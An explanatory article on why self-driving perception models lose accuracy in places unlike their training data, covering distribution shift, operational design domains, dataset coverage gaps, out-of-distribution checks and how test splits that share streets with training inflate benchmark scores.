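# Self-driving perception in places without training data: why it fails, how the failure is measured and what is done about it

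## How a self-driving car learns to see

A self-driving car recognises roads, vehicles and people with machine-learning models, which developers train on recordings from particular places. The widely used KITTI dataset, for example, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day and in clear weather. If a car in the United States uses a detector trained only on KITTI, it will soon encounter a Ford F-Series pickup truck, which is 5.3 metres long. The sensors detect only the near side of the truck, so the detector has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data. The best-selling car in Germany, the Volkswagen Golf, is about 4 metres long. The detector therefore draws a box that is too short, leaving part of the truck in space that the car registers as empty road. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this truck to explain its experimental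 results, in which detectors moved between datasets still found most of the cars but got their dimensions wrong.

Other systems may adapt better to new places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has begun autonomous tests in London. Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* reports that a Waymo founder, assessing the company's own product, described its core driving AI as "generalizing very well" there. This claim is compatible with what happened with the truck, since some parts of recognition can carry over to a new place while others do not. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the system works.

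### From sensor data to a description of the road

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as four stages in sequence: sense, understand, decide and act. The perception stack covers the first two. It consists of the sensors and the models that turn their data into a description of the road and the objects on it.

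A Waymo car carries three kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up colour and texture, which the car needs to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long each takes to come back, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this combination indispensable, but acknowledges a long industry debate about whether cameras alone would be enough.

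An object detector takes this data and outputs, for each object, a box in three dimensions (a centre, a length, width and height, and a heading), a class such as car or cyclist, and a confidence score. Wang and colleagues tested two lidar detectors, PIXOR and PointRCNN. PIXOR sorts the points into a grid of cells and processes the grid much as other networks process an image. PointRCNN computes features for each point, proposes rough boxes and then refines them. Both detectors learn to produce the confidence score in the same training as the box. Nothing in ordinary training forces the score down for an object unlike anything in the training data, so a detector can be confident about such an object and still be wrong.

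Kerbs, verges and puddles do not fit in bounding boxes, so the stack uses segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar cloud. The model chooses from a fixed list of classes designed around the roads of a particular place. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and Namboodiri, 2018), which labelled 10,004 images from Indian roads, needed classes that Cityscapes, a popular benchmark of city streets, did not have, including one for drivable ground beside the road. A model without that class will still label the verge with whichever of its existing classes scores highest.

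Many stacks then combine their sensor data in a bird's-eye view, a plan of the surroundings from above with the car at its centre. Lidar measures distance, so its points can go directly into this plan. Camera pixels carry no distance, so a model has to estimate their depth first, which it has also learned to do from past data. An object stays the same size anywhere in the plan, whereas in a camera image it shrinks as it moves away.

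The planner, which decides where to drive, receives the resulting list of objects with their class, size, position, heading and speed, plus the lanes, the free space and the state of the traffic lights. It predicts how the objects will move and picks a path. In the simplest design, the planner has no access to the raw sensor data, so it cannot recover an object the detector missed, such as a hand cart.

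### Scoring the output

Most results on new places are reported as one of three scores. The simplest is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between a predicted box and the true one divided by the area or volume they cover together. Suppose the pickup is 5.3 metres long, 2.0 metres wide and 1.9 metres high, and the detector draws a box of 4.0 by 2.0 by 1.5 metres that lies wholly inside the true one. From above, the boxes share 8.0 square metres out of 10.6, an IoU of 0.75. In three dimensions they share 12.0 cubic metres out of 20.1, an IoU of 0.60. Wang and colleagues counted a car as correctly detected only if the IoU exceeded 0.7, so this box would count as a correct detection in the bird's-eye view but not in 3D.

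Average precision (AP) combines such verdicts into one score for a whole test set. A scoring program ranks all the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list. Each time it reaches a box that matches a real car not yet found, it records the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that were right. It then averages these values over all the real cars, counting zero for each car the detector missed. If there are four real cars and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, and AP is about 69 out of 100. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the calculation, but in all of them a detector loses points both for cars it misses and for confident boxes around nothing.

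Segmentation is usually scored by mean IoU, which is the IoU of predicted and true pixels for each class, averaged over the classes. If an image has 900 pixels of road and 100 of auto-rickshaw, and the model labels 60 of the rickshaw pixels as road, 94 per cent of the pixels are right. The IoU is 0.94 for road (900 out of 960) but only 0.40 for rickshaw. The mean IoU of 0.67 therefore reflects the errors on the rickshaw much more than the share of correct pixels does.

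### Models that go straight from images to a path

An end-to-end model replaces the chain of separate parts with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vanhoucke) presents a research example called EMMA, built on Google's multimodal model Gemini. EMMA takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's own recent motion, and outputs a series of points for the car to drive through. Fortune (2026) describes the system built by Wayve, a British developer, as an AI trained on millions of hours of fleet driving, without detailed maps or hand-written safety rules.

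End-to-end driving goes from camera to path without a hand-designed list of objects in between, which would discard information. But it leaves engineers little to inspect when something goes wrong. Waymo makes this objection to pure end-to-end driving and has built a hybrid, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are numbers that carry detail the object list leaves out. A second, slower model, trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes. A decoder turns the output of both into predictions, maps and candidate paths, and a separate onboard layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than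 people think* finds the two companies' designs closer than the argument suggests.

An end-to-end model still depends on local data, but the errors caused by missing data are harder to find. When a system outputs boxes as an intermediate step, an engineer can lay the predicted box over a truck and see that it is a metre short. A pure end-to-end model has no box to check, so the first visible sign of the same error may be that the car cuts in too early.

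### The fleet data loop

Developers improve these models with fleet data, the recordings that their own test cars, robotaxis or customers' cars collect. Waymo describes a repeating cycle, which is easiest to follow through a single case. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a tarpaulin blowing across a motorway:

- The car records what its sensors picked up. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million autonomous miles a week, as Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, reports, so people cannot review it all.
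- A model that Waymo calls the Critic goes through the logs and flags undesirable driving, in this case the braking. Feedback from riders and residents adds further cases.
- Automatic labelling models categorise what the selected clips contain.
- Engineers retrain a large "teacher" model and then train a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs, because the teacher is too big to run in a car.
- The new version drives through simulations in which the other traffic reacts to it, and goes out to the fleet only after a safety review.

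This makes a system better where the fleet already drives. A hundred million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco will put very few auto-rickshaws in the archive, and no selection method can find examples the archive doesn't contain. In unfamiliar surroundings, the selection step can also miss recognition errors. If the stack mistakes a hand cart for a parked car and the robotaxi passes it smoothly, a critic designed to detect bad driving may flag nothing. Even if the clip is selected, a labelling model with the same gaps in its training may repeat the error.

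Getting into the loop also requires local recordings. Waymo sent cars around London to collect data months ahead of any commercial service. Elsewhere, the law can make using such recordings difficult, as Tesla has found with recordings from China. Away from roads, the terrain is another obstacle. According to DARPA's *RACER*, an American military research programme, off-road autonomy lags because the terrain is so complex.

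### Background models

Live sensor data is often incomplete. A distant car returns only a few lidar points, and rain hides lane markings. The driving software then relies more on its background models, the information it brings to a scene besides the live data.

An HD map is a map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, accurate to centimetres, that the developer makes before the service starts. Waymo uses it as an input alongside the sensors and finds it most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. If the map already contains the lanes, the on-board computer can use more of its processing power to detect what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Each map covers one specific place, so someone has to drive through the next city and map it before the car can have the same information there.

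Learned object sizes are less visible because no engineer writes them down. A detector learns them during training and uses them to estimate where the far end of a car is when the sensors reach only the near end. Wang and colleagues found that a detector trained on Waymo's American data drew boxes in Germany that were close in size to the American cars, although the German cars were smaller.

Models pretrained on images and text from outside the fleet supply general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be physically clear. An object list would show the lane as passable, but a vision-language model (one that handles images and text together) can recognise the scene as a reason to turn around. Vanhoucke shows such a model being used to determine whether a car may park at a given spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m. Waymo also reports that these models are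 too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail, so they can help interpret a scene but cannot replace the detector that measures where things are.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others when preparing a system for a new place. A missing map is obvious before the first drive. A wrong size, or a wrong association from pretraining, produces output that looks ordinary, so engineers can find the error only by comparing the output with local ground truth.

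### What can change between two places

Data is in-distribution for a model if it resembles the training data closely enough that the accuracy measured in testing still applies. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). In the definitions that follow, *x* is the input (such as an image), *y* is the correct label, *p* stands for the probabilities in the training data, and *q* stands for those in the new place. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on a different machine-learning problem, defines three ways in which *q* can differ from *p*.

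In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same: *q(x)* ≠ *p(x)*, while *q(y | x)* = *p(y | x)*. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model only approximated the link between image and label for the kinds of images it trained on, which did not include dark ones. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names light and weather as the causes of covariate shift in driving. A different lidar has a similar effect. The Boston and Singapore recordings that Wang and colleagues used came from a single 32-beam lidar and KITTI's from a 64-beam one, so a comparison between such datasets mixes a change of place with a change of equipment.

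In **prior probability shift**, or label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before: *q(y)* ≠ *p(y)*, with *q(x | y)* = *p(x | y)*. In *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, a Wayve executive says that London has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The article does not explain how Wayve counted. Even a much smaller difference would matter, because poor performance on cyclists can barely affect a model's overall score in a city with few of them but largely determine it in a city with many.

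In **concept shift**, the same input requires a different answer: *q(y | x)* ≠ *p(y | x)*, with *q(x)* = *p(x)*. For example, at a British pelican crossing the amber light flashes after the red, and The Highway Code's *Pelican crossings* requires drivers to give way to anyone on the crossing, though they may proceed with caution if it is empty. If a model trained in another country has learned that flashing amber is only a general warning, whether its perception has failed depends on what it outputs. The label "flashing amber" is correct in both countries, so a model that outputs it has perceived the light correctly, and the mistake is in the driving rule applied afterward. An end-to-end model outputs a path, so the wrong meaning is part of what it has learned.

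A real place usually differs from the training data in more than one of these ways. Varma and colleagues found that their Indian data had a different mix of classes, more variety within most classes, and some new classes. None of the three formulas describes a new class well, because the model has no label *y* for it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) separates covariate shift, where the scene still contains the kinds of things the model trained on, from semantic shift. An animal-drawn cart is an example of semantic shift if the model has no class for carts.

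### The operational design domain, and what counts as rare

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that a developer designs a driving system to handle. A small ODD might cover the streets of central Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, day or night, but not in snow. If it snows, the car is outside its ODD, and according to Hodge and colleagues, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold there.

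A scene can be inside a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer says it is designed for, and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike most of its training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may still fail on the European sign because it appears in only a few training images. A developer can quickly add a city to the ODD, but that doesn't widen the range of scenes the model handles well, which depends on data and training.

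Some objects are missing from the training data because they are rare everywhere, such as burning vehicles, and others because they are rare where the data was collected. Auto-rickshaws, hand carts and animals on the road are everyday traffic in the Indian recordings of *IDD-3D* (2022), a dataset with lidar and six cameras, but are close to absent from most American datasets. Both kinds may be out-of-distribution for a system from Phoenix, but they need different responses. A car that encounters a burning vehicle once in several years can stop and wait for help; Waymo's cars can already ask a remote operator about unusual situations, according to Koopman. Doing the same for every auto-rickshaw would bring the service to a halt. A long enough test in Phoenix will eventually include a burning vehicle, but another year of testing there will do very little for auto-rickshaws.

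## Comparing a new place with the training data

A developer can find gaps in its training data without sending a car to the new place. It lists the conditions there, counts how often each one occurs in the training data, and marks those with few or no examples. A developer in Phoenix could learn this way that it has too few examples of auto-rickshaws to drive in Bangalore. The team can then use the list to decide what to test first and what data to collect.

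### Describing the place

Two engineers who describe the same city from memory will produce different lists, so the work starts from a fixed set of headings. The international standards body ISO (2023) published one in its standard ISO 34503, which sets out how to write down an operational design domain. It sorts conditions into three groups:

- Scenery is whatever stays in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges. The headings cover zones, junctions, special and temporary structures, and the drivable area, with separate entries for its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.
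- Environmental conditions are air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates such as fog and dust, illumination, and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated car itself.

ISO also separates the ODD, which is the set of conditions the system is designed for, from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions at the place where the car will work. If the place has conditions that the ODD lacks, the developer has to add measures to deal with the risk. Adding "light snow" to an ODD doesn't add pictures of snow to the model's training data, so perception needs a further check.

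In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) propose a method for that check, developed for trucks and trams in cities. They treat everything the sensors captured in a dataset as its "recorded ODD" and compare this with the ODD the developer wants. The recorded ODD includes the sensor set-up, since a camera high on a truck has a different view from one on a car. The team then records data to fill the gaps and repeats the comparison until the coverage is adequate.

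Part of the comparison can be done without driving. Kroth and colleagues use the road network and roadside structures in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, to find cobbled streets, narrow junctions, height limits and tram crossings. They take past weather from Open-Meteo, whose figures come from weather models and may not match the conditions a car encountered on a given street. No comparable database covers roadworks or the mix of road users. Datasets label the mix of road users better than almost anything else, but for a new city a team has to get it from local traffic counts or recordings.

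Road surface falls in between. Randhawa, Aygün and colleagues (2024) report in *Paved or unpaved?* that OpenStreetMap gives a surface type for only 30 to 40 per cent of the world's road network. Volunteers sorted street photographs from 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa into paved and unpaved, and the researchers trained an image classifier on them. They then ran it on 105 million photographs from Mapillary, where the public uploads street images. The results cover about 36 per cent of the world's road length, so a team can often estimate the length of unpaved road in a service area before visiting it.

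### Counting what the archive contains

Varma and colleagues compared Indian roads with Cityscapes in this way. Their images come from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, and their 34 classes include auto-rickshaw, animal, billboard and kerb, which Cityscapes lacks. They split flat ground into road, other ground that a car can drive on but not safely, and ground that it cannot drive on.

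The reasons for the added classes came from the failures of a model trained on Cityscapes. It reached a mean IoU of 70 per cent on Cityscapes, but on Indian images it often labelled the flat ground beside the road as road. In Cityscapes a pavement or barrier usually borders the carriageway, so the model had few examples from which to learn the difference. On many Indian roads the verge is mud, and mud also covers part of the road. Auto-rickshaws got their own class because they move differently from cars, and billboards got one because they can help a car work out where it is. A billboard can also identify a vehicle, such as a driving-school car with a sign on its roof.

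Counts from two datasets are comparable only after adjusting for the number of images. The Indian dataset has 5 to 10 times as many pixels as Cityscapes for most vehicle classes and almost twice as many individual road users, but it also has about twice as many labelled images. Per image, the number of road users is roughly the same, while most vehicle classes fill perhaps 2.5 to 5 times as many pixels, which is consistent with vehicles being closer and more of them being trucks and buses. These figures do not show the typical mix of traffic on Indian roads, because Varma and colleagues picked more images from crowded places such as junctions.

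A new class can also have very little labelled data. One of their photographs shows a herd of buffalo on the road at dusk, yet "animal" is among the classes with the fewest labelled pixels. A total for all animals also wouldn't show which species were labelled, which mattered when Volvo took its cars to Australia and encountered kangaroos. The comparison also depends on which release of a dataset is used. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) describes the Indian dataset as 20,000 images from 182 drives. A release with twice the images from the same number of drives will not contain twice the variety.

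*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) counts the adverse-weather and night images in BDD100K, a large American dataset, and presents a new dataset to fill the gaps. Both columns give the number of images in which people had labelled every pixel by class.

| Condition | BDD100K (10,000 images in all) | ACDC (4,006 images in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23 | 1,000 |
| Rain | 213 | 1,000 |
| Night | 345 | 1,006 |
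| Snow | 765 | 1,000 |

The BDD100K column would be very different for another task. About 40 per cent of BDD100K's object detection images were taken at night, compared with 3 per cent of its segmentation images. A gap list therefore needs a separate count for each kind of label. If it has only one row for "night", a team could wrongly conclude that its segmentation model was trained on many night images.

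ACDC also shows why such data is scarce. Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same Swiss routes in bad conditions and in clear daylight, and matched the two sets of images by GPS. Annotators could then use the clear image to label what fog or darkness hid in the other. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. The team kept the conditions separate, so the fog images come from daytime without rain or snow. In a gap list, ACDC can therefore fill the row for fog but not the row for fog at night.

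The number of such combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. The small camera benchmark in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has four kinds of route and six weather and lighting conditions, which make 25 combinations with one extra case for good light. Ten attributes with four values each would give more than a million, which no fleet can cover. A workable compromise is to check every pair of values from different attributes, which leaves 720 pairs to cover.

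Newer datasets add many frames, but each one leaves particular cells empty:

- *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 real frames from a lidar that stores the whole returning light signal. The fog was artificial and the labelled vehicles were all nearby.
- *FogDrive* (2026) has 132,996 frames with graded fog, all from a simulator with six virtual towns.
- *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) labels 30,104 cars in snow. Its 4,100 lidar frames come from 2,050 distinct scans, each used twice after rotation, and the dataset leaves out all other classes because they were too rare in the snowy scenes. For pedestrians in snow it adds nothing.

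A fleet archive is too big for people to tag by hand, so the counts often depend on tags from another model. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models could identify the weather in 800 images from northern Europe. The best model recognised dense fog by day in 96 per cent of cases, but light fog at night in only 9 per cent. It also tagged 53 of 200 clear frames as snow, mostly where it tagged snow on the ground as well, so it may have applied a different definition of snow from the people who labelled the data. An archive tagged this way would appear to have much less light fog at night than it really had. Before relying on such counts, a team can check a few hundred tags by hand for each condition that matters.

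### Where driving data comes from

Driving datasets cover some parts of the world much better than others. Of the 191 datasets in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024), 40 came from the United States, 24 from Germany, 16 from China and 35 from simulators. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveys 78 datasets. The 59 that name the countries where they were recorded cover an average of 1.8 countries each, and none includes recordings from Africa, South America or Central Asia.

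Yoo and colleagues searched more widely, starting from over 26,000 papers, and found more than 600 datasets of real driving from nearly 50 countries, on every inhabited continent. Most get little use. Research concentrates on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover a handful of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore. The two surveys differ mainly in the breadth of their searches, which suggests that a team with an empty row should look for small local datasets before it sends out a car. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, describes labelled images of unpaved roads around Salvador in Brazil, although the images do not cover every kind of bad visibility at every site.

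New recordings still tend to come from familiar places. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents KITScenes, a dataset of 11.8 hours and 339 km of driving in three German cities. One of them is Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded more than a decade earlier.

Africa is the clearest case of a region with little training data and little street imagery from which a team could describe it remotely. Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, call the scarcity of driving datasets from its urban, rural and unpaved roads a key obstacle. Randhawa and colleagues quote an African Development Bank figure that 53 per cent of African roads are unpaved. Of the 2.2 billion Mapillary image records they retrieved, 34 million, or about 1.5 per cent, came from Africa. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy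 in Global Street View Data* (2025) generally leaves out North African cities because neither Mapillary nor Google Street View covers them well.

All these surveys cover public data. A robotaxi company has a much larger private archive that only the company can count. That archive is also geographically limited. Waymo, for example, carried passengers in 11 American metropolitan areas in May 2026, according to Yoo and colleagues.

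### How often a gap will matter

How much a gap in the training data matters depends on how often the car will meet the missing condition. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has driven 100 million km at home and met cattle on the road once per 10 million km, so its archive has 10 examples. In the new place, cars meet cattle once per 500 km. Fifty cars that each drive 200 km a day would cover 10,000 km and meet cattle 20 times a day, which is twice the number of examples in the archive.

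Suppose the perception stack handles nine out of ten of these encounters correctly. At home that means one error per 100 million km, which may never appear in a test, but in the new place it means two errors a day. The model recognises cattle as well as before, but it makes 20,000 times as many errors per kilometre. The team can rank the list by multiplying each item's local encounter rate by a guess at its error rate.

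The local rate has to come from somewhere, and a short survey drive can easily miss it. If a condition occurs on average once every *r* kilometres, and the encounters are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in *d* kilometres is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*d*/*r*).

For a 95 per cent chance of at least one encounter, *d* has to be about three times *r*, which is 1,500 km for the cattle. A recording as long as the 339 km in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* would have a 49 per cent chance of including any cattle. Real encounters also cluster. Ten thousand kilometres driven in the dry season provide very little information about the monsoon, so survey drives have to be spread over seasons, hours and districts as well as being long enough.

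### Comparing the images themselves

Everything so far depends on somebody having named the attribute. Engineers can also compare images directly, with a pretrained vision model that turns each one into an embedding, here a list of several hundred numbers. Images that look alike to the model get embeddings that lie close together. Randhawa and colleagues point to earlier studies that compared the appearance of places with features of this kind. A team could proceed as follows:

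1. Embed a large sample of the training images, a sample from home drives that were not used for training, and a sample from the new place.
2. For each image *x* in the last two samples, compute *d*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖. Here *f* is the embedding and *x*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th nearest training image. With *k* at 10, say, one stray picture of a hand cart in the archive is not enough to make hand carts count as covered.
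3. Set a threshold that only 5 per cent of the unused home images exceed.
4. Count how many images from the new place exceed it. About 5 per cent would mean that the method finds no difference, while 30 per cent would mean six times as many unusual images as at home.
5. Group those images by similarity and look at them.

A cheaper variant measures density. It summarises the training embeddings by their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how widely they spread in each direction, and computes the Mahalanobis distance

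*D*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)].

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image lies from the mean of the training data, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies little. It works poorly when the training data forms separate clusters, such as day and night images. An image halfway between the two clusters can lie near the mean and score as typical, although no training image resembles it.

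People have to do the last step, because a large distance has many possible causes. One cluster of outliers may contain images of auto-rickshaws, and another may contain images taken through a dirty lens. A different camera can shift every image. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues put their camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear conditions, so any distance between the clear and the foggy images includes the effect of the glass. A team can estimate how much of the distance comes from the equipment by recording a few familiar streets with the new camera.

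Small objects cause the opposite problem. An embedding of a whole image mostly reflects the road, buildings and sky, so a hand cart that fills 1 per cent of the picture barely changes the embedding. Engineers can embed smaller crops instead. A fixed grid of crops is safer than crops around the detector's boxes, because the detector draws no box around an object it misses.

### Familiar scenes and unlisted attributes

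Comparing images does not reveal concept shift, in which a familiar input needs a different answer. An embedding would place the flashing amber of a British pelican crossing beside flashing amber from anywhere else. Painted lanes in India can look much like painted lanes in Germany, but Varma and colleagues warn that traffic may not keep to them. Similarly, the flat verge looked familiar enough that their Cityscapes model wrongly labelled it as road.

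A team has to compare rules and customs as well as pictures to find such differences. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) contains 5,053 human-checked questions and answers about driving scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. Its Japanese questions are mostly about road signs, while the Chinese ones are often about turning rules, number plates and lane changes. A local driving instructor could supply much the same information for a country the benchmark doesn't cover.

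The checklist can reveal differences only in the attributes that someone thought to list. ISO acknowledges in the standard that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain. A heading can also be too broad. Yoo and colleagues found that SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, failed on emergency vehicles whose appearance is distinctive to a region. A developer with thousands of American ambulances in its archive would have marked emergency vehicles as covered.

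Labelling rules can make objects outside the class list easier or harder to find. Varma and colleagues gave annotators fall-back labels for things that fitted no class, so an engineer can check those regions to see what the list left out. ACDC also has a fall-back label for anything outside its 19 classes, but it excludes those pixels from training and evaluation. A team that counts only the 19 classes will miss a hand cart in a foggy image.

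## Measuring how much accuracy is lost in a new place

A list of gaps in the training data does not show how much accuracy a model loses because of them. A detector may work well on streets unlike any in its training data and fail on others that look ordinary. To measure the loss, a team has to run the model on labelled recordings from the new place. Mistakes in the test's design can make the loss look much smaller or larger than it is.

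### A test across places

Suppose a developer has a detector from Phoenix and wants to know how well it works in Bangalore. The test has five steps:

1. Train the model on the source, here Phoenix, and check its accuracy on Phoenix streets that it did not train on.
2. Freeze the model. If engineers adjust the weights, or even a confidence threshold, after looking at results from Bangalore, they are testing a partly adapted model.
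3. Run it on labelled recordings from Bangalore. The test streets must not appear in any training data, including the data for the next step.
4. Train a second model of the same design on other streets in Bangalore, with a similar number of examples, and run it on the same test recordings. Its score is the upper reference, an estimate of what the design can achieve with local data.
5. Subtract the first model's score from the second's, separately for each class, distance range and condition, such as night or rain.

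Both models are tested on the same images, so the difference between their scores in the last step measures the domain gap better than a comparison with the Phoenix score. A lower score in Bangalore than in Phoenix could simply mean that dense traffic is harder for any detector.

The difference also needs a margin of error. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, calculated their margins by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes, because frames from one drive resemble each other. They also trained two of their models three times on each set of training data, with different random seeds. For one of these models, the measured loss ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points depending on which runs they compared, so a team that trains each model once could get either figure.

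### The share of the gap closed

If the team then adapts the model to Bangalore, it can express the benefit as a share of the gap:

share closed = (*A*_adapted − *A*_source) / (*A*_target − *A*_source)

*A*_source is the accuracy of the frozen source model, *A*_target that of the locally trained reference, and *A*_adapted that of the model after adaptation, all on the same target test. A result of 0 means that the adaptation did nothing, 100 per cent means that it matched local training, and a negative result means that it made the model worse. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in AP:

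| Class | Frozen source model | After adaptation | Trained locally | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60 | 74 | 80 | 70% |
| Auto-rickshaws | 5 | 11 | 65 | 10% |
| Mean of both | 32.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 25% |

The adapted detector is nearly as good as the local one on cars but still misses most auto-rickshaws, so the mean of 25 per cent is not representative of either class.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the two reference models differ by one point, a chance difference of half a point counts as half the gap. The locally trained model may also be a poor reference because it had too little data. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) provides an example from trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where other vehicles will go. On the nuScenes dataset, a model trained on Waymo's data had an error of 3.10, and the same design trained on nuScenes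 had an error of 2.86. Training on three datasets together, including nuScenes, reduced the error to 2.27. By the formula, the combined training closed 346 per cent of the gap, mainly because nuScenes supplied only 32,000 training trajectories and the model trained on them was a weak reference. A report should therefore give the three raw scores next to the percentage.

### Tests on familiar streets

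Dataset builders often split their recordings by time, for example by using Tuesday's drive for training and Thursday's for testing. This keeps the same moving car from appearing in both sets. But a fleet drives the same streets repeatedly, so the test set still contains buildings and kerbs that appear in the training set.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on online mapping, in which a model uses live sensor data instead of a pre-built map to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, 79.4 per cent of the validation samples and 85.5 per cent of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, the shares were 45.0 and 41.9 per cent.

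They then divided the data again so that training, validation and test data came from different streets in the same cities, which left about 1 per cent overlap in nuScenes and none in Argoverse 2. In a harder version, they kept whole cities or districts out of training. The scores below are mean AP for MapTRv2, one of the best mapping models at the time. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one, and the limits used are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

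| Test | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Different streets, same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Different cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Most of the 51-point drop from the original 72.7 to 21.4 already appears on unfamiliar streets in the same cities, so it can't all be attributed to moving to a new district. In Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 square kilometres against 5 for nuScenes, new streets and new cities each lower the score by about 10 points. The rows use different test scenes, so differences of a few points mean little. The training data for the hardest nuScenes test still includes another part of Singapore.

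Lilja and colleagues concluded that the models were partly matching images to places in the training data and reproducing the maps of those places. One model, given only the current camera images, drew a side road that was not visible in any of them. They also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which helped it memorise those streets but barely improved its maps of others. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

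Testing on streets that also appear in the training data can also lead engineers to the wrong design. MapTRv2 had gained about three points from extra training in depth estimation on the original nuScenes split, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain when the training and test streets were separate. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so old benchmark tables are still somewhat useful for choosing between them.

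Unfamiliar streets differ from familiar ones in more than location. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping*, found that the farther a nuScenes validation sample was from the training data, the less its road layout resembled any in training (a correlation of 0.72). A low score far from the training streets could therefore come from missing landmarks or from an unusual junction. To separate the two, they selected near and far samples with equally familiar layouts and compared the median error in the shape of the predicted lines:

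*O*_loc = (*M*_far − *M*_close) / *M*_close

If a model's median error is 1.0 metre near the training streets and 1.5 metres elsewhere, the score is 0.5. Since the layouts are matched, this 50 per cent increase suggests that the model has memorised the places it was trained on.

A team can make a rougher check without retraining by sorting its existing test frames by distance from the training data. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), a mapping model that adds aerial images, scores 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 when retrained on a geographically separate one. Without retraining, it scores 54.0 on the original test frames that lie outside the training area, which is almost the same. There may be few such frames, though, and the same check for a larger map area had only 202.

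Overlap figures also depend on how close two locations must be to count as overlapping. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) reports 11 per cent overlap for a nuScenes split by region, but counts everything within 30 metres. A 5-metre limit would probably give a much lower figure for the same split.

Researchers have been slow to change splits. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes split two years after the problem was published, but *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues by default. For Argoverse 2, *SDTagNet* (2025) still finds scores 15 to 20 points higher on the original split.

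### Shared streets in detection and planning

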